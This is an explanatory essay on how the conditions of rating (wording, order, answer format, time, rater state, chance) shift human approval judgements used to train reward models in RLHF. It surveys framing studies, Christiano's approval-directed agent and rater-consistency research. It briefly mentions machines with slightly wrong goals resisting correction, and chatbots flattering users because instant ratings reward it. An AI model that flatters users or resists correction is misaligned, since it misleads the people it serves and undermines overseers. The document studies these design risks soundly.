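# How human approval depends on the conditions of rating, and which conditions should set the standard

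## What does it mean to predict human approval, and what is a rating context?

Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using predictions of what people would approve of. Approval here means a person's favourable or unfavourable judgement of an answer or action, given, for example, as a rating out of 10 or a choice between two options. The person judging is called the rater, and may be a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user. An approval predictor is a model that takes an item, such as a chatbot's reply, and predicts how a person would judge it.

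Developers train models to predict human approval because many tasks have no answer key. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asks which of two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Nobody can look up the answer the way they could look up who is president of the United States. But a developer can ask people, collect enough of their answers and fit a model to them.

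### From judgements to a reward model

When the predictor's output serves as the training signal for another AI system, the predictor goes by the name of reward model. Its training data usually consist of pairwise choices: a rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. Some projects collect ratings instead, for example from 1 to 5, and then make pairs by setting a higher-rated reply against a lower-rated one. The reward model gives every reply a score r, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers reply i to reply j:

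P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, since adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, also states that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. A model that learns from choices alone can therefore rank two replies, but its scores don't show whether the rater thought either was good.

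In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the system in training writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the system towards the kind of reply that scored well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one stage in a longer process that also includes training on problems where a computer can check the answer, and AI-generated judgements have replaced some of the raters' work. According to Lambert, RLHF today mainly contributes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

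### The parts of a rating context

The formula above makes a score depend only on the prompt and the reply, not on the circumstances in which the rater judged. To include those circumstances, we can write A(x, c) for the approval that one rater gives to item x in context c, where x is the reply together with its prompt. The rating context c covers everything about how the judgement is obtained except the item and the rater's identity. Even under the same known conditions, a person may give an item a 7 on one occasion and a 6 on another. Because of this chance variation, A(x, c) is best read as the average over repeated ratings. A context effect is a systematic change in A(x, c) when c changes and x stays the same.

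Two well-known projects show what c looks like in practice. One is InstructGPT. In the other, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught simulated robots and game-playing programs from human choices between short video clips. The main parts of c are these:

- Wording, which includes the instructions as well as the question. The contractors who compared video clips read a description of one or two sentences for each task. The InstructGPT raters had detailed written instructions and a shared chat room where the researchers answered their questions.
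- Order, meaning the sequence of the items and whatever the rater has judged just before. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine replies to one prompt in a single sitting.
- Answer format. Christiano and colleagues let raters call two clips equally good, or impossible to compare. Some later projects used an eight-point scale between two replies, which has no midpoint and so rules out a tie.
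- Time. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds over the average pair.
- The rater's state, such as tiredness, mood or boredom. Contractors on the video task worked through several hundred to several thousand pairs, and Lambert lists it as an open question how repetitive labelling shifts a rater's preferences.
- Information. The InstructGPT raters could not see where a reply would eventually appear or who would read it.

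The list is probably incomplete. Ouyang and colleagues add that the raters were paid and that it mattered who gave them their instructions. Their project also shows that c can easily change within a single study. They asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because this was what the researchers "really care about". The same rater, with the same views, could therefore rate a reply that helpfully explains something dangerous highly under the first instruction and poorly under the second.

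### One person and three replies

Suppose a person shows a chatbot her own work, which contains a mistake. Reply X flatters her, reply Y corrects the mistake, and reply Z avoids the issue. She rates each reply from 0 to 10, once immediately and again after thinking for half an hour. The numbers below are invented.

| Reply | What it does | A(x, c) at once | A(x, c) after half an hour's thought |
|---|---|---|---|
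| X | Flatters | 8 | 4 |
| Y | Corrects a mistake | 6 | 7 |
| Z | Evades | 3 | 2 |

Which reply she approves of most depends on when she rates them. X leads by two points if she rates them at once, and Y leads by three if she rates them after half an hour. The reply x with the highest A(x, c) is therefore undefined until we specify the context c. The table already gives all her ratings, so no further fact about them would settle the question.

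Z comes last in both columns, so we can safely say that she approves of Y more than Z without first choosing a context. Only the ranking of X and Y depends on the context, but a developer deciding how much a chatbot should flatter its users would want to know about that pair in particular.

We can't tell from the ratings alone which context should have authority over the other. Many people will feel that the second column is her real opinion, and they may be right, since she has had time to see that the correction was sound. But that argument relies on a view about what thinking time is good for, which the ratings don't contain. Time is also not the only difference between the two columns. By the end of the half hour she may have checked the mistake herself, which changes her information, and the pleasure of the praise may have worn off, which changes her state.

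### Fitting the judgements and choosing them

A predictor that learns from her immediate ratings will rank X first, while one that learns from her later ratings will rank Y first. Both could be perfectly accurate on new judgements of the kind they learned from, so their accuracy doesn't show which kind of judgement a predictor ought to match.

To measure fit, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose judgements were in the training data. The raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so 69.6% is a respectable result. But this test changed the raters while the rating context, c, stayed roughly the same, because the fifth group came from the same team and did the same job. The figures therefore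 don't measure how well the models would predict the same raters under other conditions.

The InstructGPT researchers wrote that the instructions and the setting had influenced the preferences they aligned the system to, and that they were not claiming to have found "the right source of preferences" in their raters, their customers or themselves.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question the assumption behind RLHF that a rater has a preference about a reply and that the rating task captures it. They think this is a fair approximation when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse reply plausibly meet these conditions. Judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support are more doubtful,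 since a rater may form an opinion on the spot or have none. So researchers should ask what the ratings measure before asking how to combine them.

They are concerned with answers that don't reflect a genuine preference. The three replies raise a difficulty that would remain even if every answer did. The person in the table could give X an 8 whenever she was asked for an instant rating and a 4 whenever she had half an hour, and the developer would still have to choose which column to use. Ghafouri and colleagues propose to recognise genuine preferences by their consistency across equivalent conditions of measurement. That is a sensible test, but someone has to decide which conditions count as equivalent. Two phrasings of the same question seem equivalent, but an instant reaction and half an hour's thought do not, and a rater who answers differently in those two cases has not obviously made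 a mistake.

### Christiano's approval-directed agent

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper about video clips, had met the problem in a 2014 essay, available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He was looking for an alternative to machines that pursue goals, because a machine with a slightly wrong goal may resist correction. In his proposal, a machine called Arthur predicts the rating that a human overseer called Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

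Most ratings under this scheme are hypothetical. This is a large part of its appeal, because the hypothetical Hugh can spend far longer on a decision than the real one could, and can have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. But we have to specify the conditions of a hypothetical rating. For a machine that can answer questions in ordinary language, Christiano suggested asking roughly what Hugh would answer if he understood the current situation, were asked how good action a is on a scale from 0 to 1, and had a few hours to decide. Almost every clause of that question fixes a part of c. Hugh's understanding of the situation is the information, "how good" is the wording, the scale is the format, and the few hours are the time.

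Christiano also saw that the instructions to the rater could change what the machine does. Suppose Arthur, the machine, comes to a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh, the rater, knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives across. Now suppose Hugh gives 0 to a collapse, 1 to a safe crossing and, for illustration, 0.995 to an unnecessary detour. The detour then has the higher expected rating, so Arthur takes it, even though his beliefs about the bridge haven't changed. Christiano recommended ratings of the second kind, with a heavy penalty for crossing wrongly and a light one for excess caution.

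Christiano found it harder to decide how long Hugh should think. More time could improve Hugh's judgement, but Christiano worried that very long thought might change what Hugh cares about. Hugh might lose interest in the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. It is also unclear whether longer and better-informed reflection would lead to one answer. A few hours seemed close enough to ordinary life that Hugh's values and beliefs should not drift far, and a machine can more easily predict his judgement after a short period. Christiano also offered a more exact version, which was what he himself would say after "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions". This specifies the rater's state, which the earlier question had left open. Predictability is a technical reason to choose a short period. Keeping Hugh's present priorities from shifting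 is a different kind of reason, because it assumes that those priorities deserve protection from his own further thought.

Christiano expected small errors in the specification to do little harm. He argued that if Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would merely behave half-heartedly, and people would soon notice. This is plausible for apathy but less so for flattery, because if the specification mistakenly picks out instant reactions, the machine produces reply X, which pleases the recipient, at least at first.

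The 2014 proposal was for ratings that take a few hours, while contractors in 2017 spent three to five seconds comparing each pair of clips. This is partly because the tasks were different, and a rater can quickly see whether a simulated robot has fallen over. Longer ratings also require far more human time. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each of their simulated robots, and no experiment with human raters took more than about five hours of human time. At three hours each, 700 comparisons would take 2,100 hours, which is more than a working year. A predictor of the few-hours rating would therefore have to learn mostly from judgements that people made in some other context.

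## How much do wording, order and answer format change approval?

When a predictor learns from ratings in one context and is used in place of ratings in another, how much accuracy it loses depends on how much approval differs between the two. Wording, order and answer format are sensible to test first because a researcher can change them without changing the item being rated.

Most studies of these effects give different versions of a question to different people, so they measure how a group's average answer shifts but not how A(x, c) changes for any one rater. If a study assigns the versions at random, a large enough gap between the groups must come from the context. The gap is only a minimum for the share of people affected, because people who would switch in opposite directions cancel each other out.

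### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known example is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave to university students in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and the students choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose A. Another 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die, and under programme D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although it has the same outcome as A.

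Support for the certain option therefore fell by 50 percentage points. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently had they read the other version. To explain this, Tversky and Kahneman propose that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses. Describing the outcomes as lives saved makes 600 deaths the reference point, while describing them as deaths makes the reference point zero deaths.

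Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the experiment as part of a project that tested 13 psychological effects on 36 samples, with 6,344 people in total. The disease problem had an effect size of 0.60, measured as Cohen's d, according to FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an online record of replications. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An effect of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of nearly 30 percentage points if answers split about evenly overall. The same conversion puts the 1981 result at about 1.15, so the effect in the replication was roughly half as large, but still large enough to leave no serious doubt that it exists. It also varied little from sample to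 sample.

FORRT lists four replications of the 1981 paper, all successful, but they don't all test the same problem. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) used another problem from the paper, which asks whether people would travel to a different branch of a shop for a discount. Among 7,228 participants, 49% of those offered the discount on a cheap item said they would go, compared with 32% of those offered it on an expensive one (d = 0.40).

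Making a moral judgement is somewhat more like approving of an answer than responding to a discount or choosing between gambles is. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, in which people made moral judgements about options described by their good or bad outcomes. Where different people saw the two versions, the average effect was d = 0.50. The effect was about as strong in scenarios where no lives were at risk (0.43) as in those where lives were at risk (0.51), and students were no more susceptible than other people.

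The published studies probably exaggerate the effect. Small studies with weak results were conspicuously missing, and suspiciously many results fell right at the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this by adding 93 hypothetical missing results, enough to make the spread of results symmetrical, which reduced the effect to 0.22, or about 11 percentage points on an even split. This correction is reliable only if unbiased results would be symmetrical. For the disease problem, 0.60 is the better figure because Klein and colleagues reported the results from all their samples. For moral judgements in general, somewhere between 0.22 and 0.50 seems reasonable.

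Some critics reply that the two descriptions are not equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, for instance, and it doesn't mention the other 400. If so, some of the shift is a sensible response to different information. McDonald and colleagues answer that this has to be argued case by case and would not change the size of the measured effects. Even if the critics are right about the cause, a developer would still get different ratings from two phrasings that looked interchangeable.

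### Asking about a feature and asking about a rule

Changing the verb in a question can have an even larger effect. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans said "no" when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said "yes" when asked whether it should forbid them. Not allowing a speech and forbidding it mean nearly the same thing, but forbidding sounds harsher. Klein and colleagues found that Rugg's study had underestimated this effect, which they count among the very large ones in their project. The effect varied more between samples than the effect in the disease problem did.

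Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, studied a difference in wording that matters for training data. Suppose a developer wants a model to detect comments that break a forum's rules. She could ask raters whether each comment breaks the rules. Or she could ask whether it has features the rules prohibit, such as obscene language, and have a computer apply the rules to their answers. The two methods seem interchangeable if the rules prohibit only those features.

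To test this, the researchers wrote four simple codes, each prohibiting three features, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. They collected 2,000 images or texts for each code, and 20 online workers judged every item under each of two methods. One group answered yes or no for each feature without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. The other group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

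Raters were less likely to find a violation when asked about the rule. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Averaging the size of each item's gap, regardless of direction, raises these figures to about 10 and 20 points. The higher figures are less informative because, with 20 raters per group, chance alone would produce a gap of about 13 points on an item that divides raters evenly.

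Counting any one of three features as a violation could explain part of the result, since a single careless "yes" is enough. But raters who had read the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so the counting method can't explain all of it. This second comparison is weak too, because those raters marked features as reasons for a verdict they had just given, and anyone who had found no violation had little cause to mark any.

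A skirt that is short for an office may not be short for a party, so Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether missing context explained the gap between answers about features and answers about the rule. They told a further group of raters the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, but still asked only about features. The gap remained. On a smaller set of items, they also asked whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated it, and found no significant difference. This suggests that switching from negative to positive wording, which matters so much in the disease problem, does not always matter, although the smaller set may have been too small to reveal a modest effect.

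Balagopalan and colleagues don't think either group was making a mistake. Raters may give the benefit of the doubt when judging violations because wrongly finding one could get the dog's owner in trouble, which does more harm than wrongly calling a dog large. The researchers argue that a system meant to reproduce human verdicts on rules should learn from such verdicts. That is persuasive for a forum moderator, but a developer who wanted to know how often comments contain obscene language would have a reason to ask raters whether each comment contains it, rather than whether it breaks a rule.

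### Changing raters' choices on purpose

RLHF algorithms assume a formula for how people choose between two options. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the rating context to try to make people choose the way the formula assumes.

Participants learned a driving game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. A path can be good because the vehicle earns many points within it, or because it is close to the best available play. A path that collects coins while heading away from the destination can be good in the first sense but not the second. Everyone had learned the same scoring system, so the researchers could attribute differences between groups to how the choices were collected rather than to what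 people thought worth achieving.

Showing people a number clearly shifted their choices towards the paths it favoured, even though nobody told them to use it. In groups of about 40, some participants saw each path's points total on the screen and others saw how far the path fell short of the best play. Training people to calculate the number also shifted their choices, in groups of ten. When those trained in one game judged paths in another, the training carried over for the points total but not for the shortfall, which is harder to calculate. The researchers suspect that participants were tired by then.

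Rewording the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", had much less effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly towards the points total, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, one question did not shift choices significantly towards the criterion the researchers intended, but did shift them towards a different one.

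These wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group. Each person made many choices, and the statistical tests compared choices rather than people, so a few unusual participants could have produced a significant result. The experiments are too small to show how much the wording of a question matters in general. But they are a reason to test a new wording before relying on it, since even people who designed a question to have a particular effect could not be sure it would.

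### What the rater has just seen

A 1950 survey experiment asked Americans whether communist countries should let in American reporters, and whether the United States should let in communist reporters. People were more willing to admit communist reporters if they had first answered the question about American reporters. Klein and colleagues replicated the effect with North Korea or another suitable country in place of the communist bloc.

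Moral judgements can shift in the same way. McDonald and colleagues trace this finding to a 1996 paper by Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill and note that several later studies agree. Balagopalan and colleagues describe a legal example in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated how likely he was to have committed the act.

Order doesn't always matter. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference in how raters judged violations before and after marking the prohibited features. Klein and colleagues presented most of their experiments in random order and found that none of the effects depended on its place in the session, but those experiments had little to do with one another. An earlier question seems to matter most when it bears on the later one, as in the case of the reporters.

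This suggests that some order effects are defensible. Someone who has just demanded access for American reporters has been reminded of a principle of equal treatment, and may reasonably apply it to the next question. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, respond to the argument that intuitive judgements are unreliable because they depend on the order of the cases. They distinguish two effects. It is well established that people judge a case differently after seeing another one, but this need not be a fault, because the earlier case may have given them a relevant consideration. It would be more troubling if people who had seen all the same cases ended up with different views because of the order, but Horne and Livengood think the evidence for that is weak. They add that a principle strict enough to condemn this second effect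 would also count against deliberation, testimony, memory and perception, which are all sensitive to order in the same sense.

The defence doesn't cover every case. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason. A pair's position gave no information about its quality, so people had nothing to update on.

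A developer could apply Horne and Livengood's distinction by letting raters revise their earlier ratings after they have seen all the replies. If the revised ratings agree regardless of order, the earlier replies probably gave raters considerations that everyone has by the end. This would not settle whether a reply should be rated alongside others or alone. The InstructGPT raters saw several replies at once, but a user normally sees one, and may never be bothered by a weakness that would be obvious next to a better reply.

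### Scores and choices

Since the early 1970s psychologists have known that people can rank the same two options differently depending on how they answer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a poor chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern psychologists call a preference reversal.

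A developer who turns scores into pairs for a reward model assumes that people would show the same preferences if they compared the answers directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time. People scored single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared answers in pairs, with ties allowed. Across 500 pairs, the scores and the direct comparisons gave the same result only 40.6% of the time.

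In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. This is a mild disagreement, and it arises easily when a scale has only seven points. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs. That is still substantial, because both formats produced a winner in only 41.5% of the pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of those.

People also disagree with one another when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's pairwise choices with the majority view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, agreement between formats is 63.1%. The comparison is rough, since the two figures may not combine individual judgements in the same way. But it suggests that much of the apparent conflict between formats could be ordinary disagreement between people and chance variation.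 To isolate the effect of format, the same people would have to judge the same answers repeatedly in both formats.

The second half of the paper provides better evidence of a format effect. Bansal and colleagues compared two systems that each picked the best of 64 answers, one using a reward model trained on scores and the other using a reward model trained on pairwise choices. When people judged the results by pairwise choice, the system trained on choices beat a reference model 45.1% of the time, against 39.2% for the system trained on scores. When people judged by scores, the two systems were less than a percentage point apart. So which system was judged better depended on the evaluation format.

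The reason is less clear. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people reward dense answers when scoring and accurate ones when comparing, but in an example they discuss, the comparing raters liked the denser answer and the scoring raters marked it down.

Answer format can also determine whether another context effect shows up. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies with 9,672 participants who read moral dilemmas in their native language or a foreign one. People were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good when they read in a foreign language, with an average effect of 0.23 on a scale close to Cohen's d. For impersonal dilemmas, in which the harm is more indirect, the effect was 0.27 when people answered on a multi-point scale and only 0.05 when they chose between two options. On a scale, people can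 report a small loss of confidence that wouldn't change a yes-or-no answer. Developers who collect only binary choices may therefore miss some context effects on their raters.

### Would raters notice if someone swapped their choice?

In a study by Wu, 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and had to explain some of their choices on a separate page. In four of the 20 trials, that page showed the reply the participant had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it. Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never did. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness, and had previously found it with photographs of faces and with moral attitudes.

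The result is weaker evidence about context effects, and less damaging to RLHF, than it may seem. Wu did not vary the conditions under which people made their original choices, so the experiment can't show that those conditions produced the choices. It shows that people can fail to notice when their choice is swapped, perhaps because they forgot which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked or trusted the website over their own memory. Ordinary rating software also records a choice when the rater makes it, so failing to notice a later swap would not corrupt the data.

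In 34.5% of the swapped trials, people justified their choice with details from the reply they had originally picked, even though the page showed them the other one. In 21%, they accepted the substitute and praised its contents, and in 35.5% the explanation was too vague to match to either reply. So the original choice still influenced the explanation in at least a third of the trials. Language models did most of the sorting, with some manual checks, so the exact shares are less certain than the 9%.

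Wu also tested how errors in the recorded choices affect a reward model. He flipped different shares of the labels at random in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained a smaller and a larger model on the results. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected reply for the smaller model, while the larger one needed 33% for the same drop. Accuracy on the usual test fell only slightly. For the smaller model, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5 points.

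The reason is that accuracy depends only on which reply gets the higher score. If the gap between two scores shrinks from 1 to 0.5, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the better reply falls from 73% to 62%, but the model still ranks the pair correctly. Flipping the 30% of labels on which the model had the least clear preference did far more harm than flipping the 30% on which it had the clearest. This experiment shows how a reward model responds to unreliable labels and how easily a developer could miss them. It doesn't measure how many labels are unreliable in practice, and neither does the finding that 91% of swaps went unnoticed.

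### Which effects are largest and most reliable?

The table ranks the effects roughly by size, although the studies measured them in different units. It omits choice blindness, which is not a change in approval between two contexts.

| Change in context | Size | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow" or "forbid" | 16 percentage points in 1941, larger in the replication | High, though the size varies between samples |
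| Lives saved or lives lost | d = 0.60 for the disease problem, about 0.2 to 0.5 for moral judgements | High for the disease problem, but publication bias blurs the wider figure |
| Asking about features or about a rule | From under 8 to 20 percentage points | Fairly high, from one large study with four sets of items |
| Scores or pairwise choices | Opposite winners in 14% of pairs | Low, because ordinary disagreement may explain much of it |
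| A related question beforehand | Depends on how the questions are related | High for the question about reporters, with no effect in some other tests |
| Rewording the question in the driving game | Small | Low, with nine or ten people per group |

The largest and best-replicated effects come from questions about political speech and epidemics, while the evidence on chatbot replies is newer and weaker. Of the well-measured cases, the forum comments in the study by Balagopalan and colleagues are perhaps the most similar to chatbot replies, and the average shift there was under 8 points.

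Particular items can shift much more than that average. For school meals, Balagopalan and colleagues found a significant difference between the two questions on 38% of all items, but on 63% of the items raters disagreed about. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that scores and choices conflicted mostly when two answers were close in quality. Wording and format are therefore most likely to matter when the decision is already difficult, and unlikely to make raters prefer a terrible reply to a good one.

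## How much do time pressure, fatigue, mood and chance change approval?

Ratings vary partly by chance, so if someone scores a reply differently in a hurry than at leisure, the hurry may not be the cause. Researchers measure this chance variation by having people judge the same item again.

### Judging the same case again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

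The analysis covered the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated pair differed from that person's usual answer. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and much less consistent when the facts were evenly split.

These percentages make people look more consistent than comparing two of their answers would. Suppose someone sees the same pair of patients ten times and picks patient A eight times and patient B twice. Only 20% of her answers differ from her usual one, but two of her answers drawn at random would conflict 36% of the time (16 of 45 possible combinations).

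Earlier, smaller studies found much the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, over as many as ten sessions. People departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on controversial pairs, compared with about 1% on the pairs in the larger study where almost everyone agreed. Misclicks can't explain the difference, because the larger study asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed it in fewer than 2% of cases.

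Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, since it was greater when a person found the choice difficult, weighed more of the facts or took longer to answer. But these factors could predict how often someone changes her answer even if each change were random. The statistical models that the researchers fitted to each person's answers in each session provide better evidence of real change. The models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12), so a small part of the variation may be a gradual change of mind.

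There is less evidence about chatbot replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 pairs (68%). The figure was 74% where they had first called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, but the sample is too small to be confident of that difference. Participants could also call two replies about the same, so in some of the other 24 pairs they may have switched to a tie rather than to the other reply.

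For comparison, InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The tasks were different, but if people agree with their own earlier ratings only about 68% of the time, much of the apparent disagreement between raters could be chance variation in each rater's judgments.

Chance variation also limits how accurate an approval predictor can be. A model that always predicted a person's usual answer would still be wrong whenever she gave a different one. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

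Researchers can separate a context effect from chance by checking whether answers mostly change in one direction. If 20% of people change their answers between a fast rating and a slow one, the time allowed may still have made no difference, because some answers change by chance. Chance changes go both ways and leave the group's average roughly where it was, while a context effect usually moves it. If an effect pushes people in opposite directions, the average may not move, but researchers could still detect the effect if people changed their answers more often between the two conditions than within either one.

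### Does an unstable rating express a preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that every rating expresses a preference, sort ratings into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to give one. They would exclude these ratings or give them less weight.
- A constructed preference is a judgement that someone puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It contains some information, but may not carry over to another context.
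- A measurement artefact comes from a badly designed task or a careless reading, and the remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, even if her view is not fully settled. This is the type they want models to learn from.

A search of PRISM, a public dataset in which people chat with language models and score the replies on a 100-point scale, found 683 cases in which one person scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these 136, the prompt, reply and model were identical. One person said "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

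Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They picked these cases because the scores were inconsistent. People with genuine preferences usually give consistent scores, so the sample leaves out most genuine preferences, and the 57% figure doesn't apply to PRISM ratings as a whole.

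The classification also depends partly on the researchers' judgement of the content. They counted all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and the like as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference anyone might have about such pleasantries. But PRISM often shows several replies side by side, and a plain greeting may score well beside a clumsy one and badly beside a warmer one. So some of the apparent non-attitudes could be context effects.

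In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that seemed to them to make the same request in different words, so the wording of the prompt varied, not the question about it. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

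Not everyone would accept that the pairs are equivalent. For example, one prompt asks which degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs usually hold, while its partner asks where the chief executive went to college. A rater who cares about privacy could reasonably see a difference between the two.

Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms were also more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6 to 7 points, although the paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing raters. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

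Part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale, because a rater who gives almost everything 100 has little room to contradict herself. Removing inconsistent raters could exclude people who sincerely take a more relaxed view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

One could defend the usual practice by arguing that an unstable answer is still informative. The random utility view treats a preference as a probability rather than a fixed answer. If a person picks reply A over reply B 75% of the time, she has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula expresses as a score gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. But they object that the formula can't distinguish this person from someone who has no view,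 or who is reacting to the wording or the order of the replies.

The random-utility argument works well when the variation is pure chance. A rater who picks at random will choose each reply about half the time, and with enough ratings the model will learn to score the two equally. The argument works less well when the variation depends on context. If a rater picks A whenever she is rushed and B whenever she has time, a 75% rate for A mainly reflects the researchers' decision to rush her three times out of four.

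### A few more seconds

Most research on time pressure uses dilemmas like the footbridge case, in which pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would save five others. The utilitarian answer is that pushing him is right, because it saves more lives. The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that people have an automatic emotional reaction against pushing and need deliberate reasoning to overcome it. If so, people in a hurry should give fewer utilitarian answers.

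Several early experiments found this, but most were small. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) mention two with 67 and 80 participants and a larger series with 508. They ran their own experiments with more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Time pressure had no significant effect on answers to four dilemmas, with 48.6% utilitarian answers in one group and 45.3% in the other. Distracting people with a second mental task made no difference either.

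*The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, with about 1,500 participants, also reports no significant effect on moral judgements. On questions where the time-pressure group had a ten-second limit, that group took 7 seconds on average and the delay group took 17, so even the slower group did not reflect for long.

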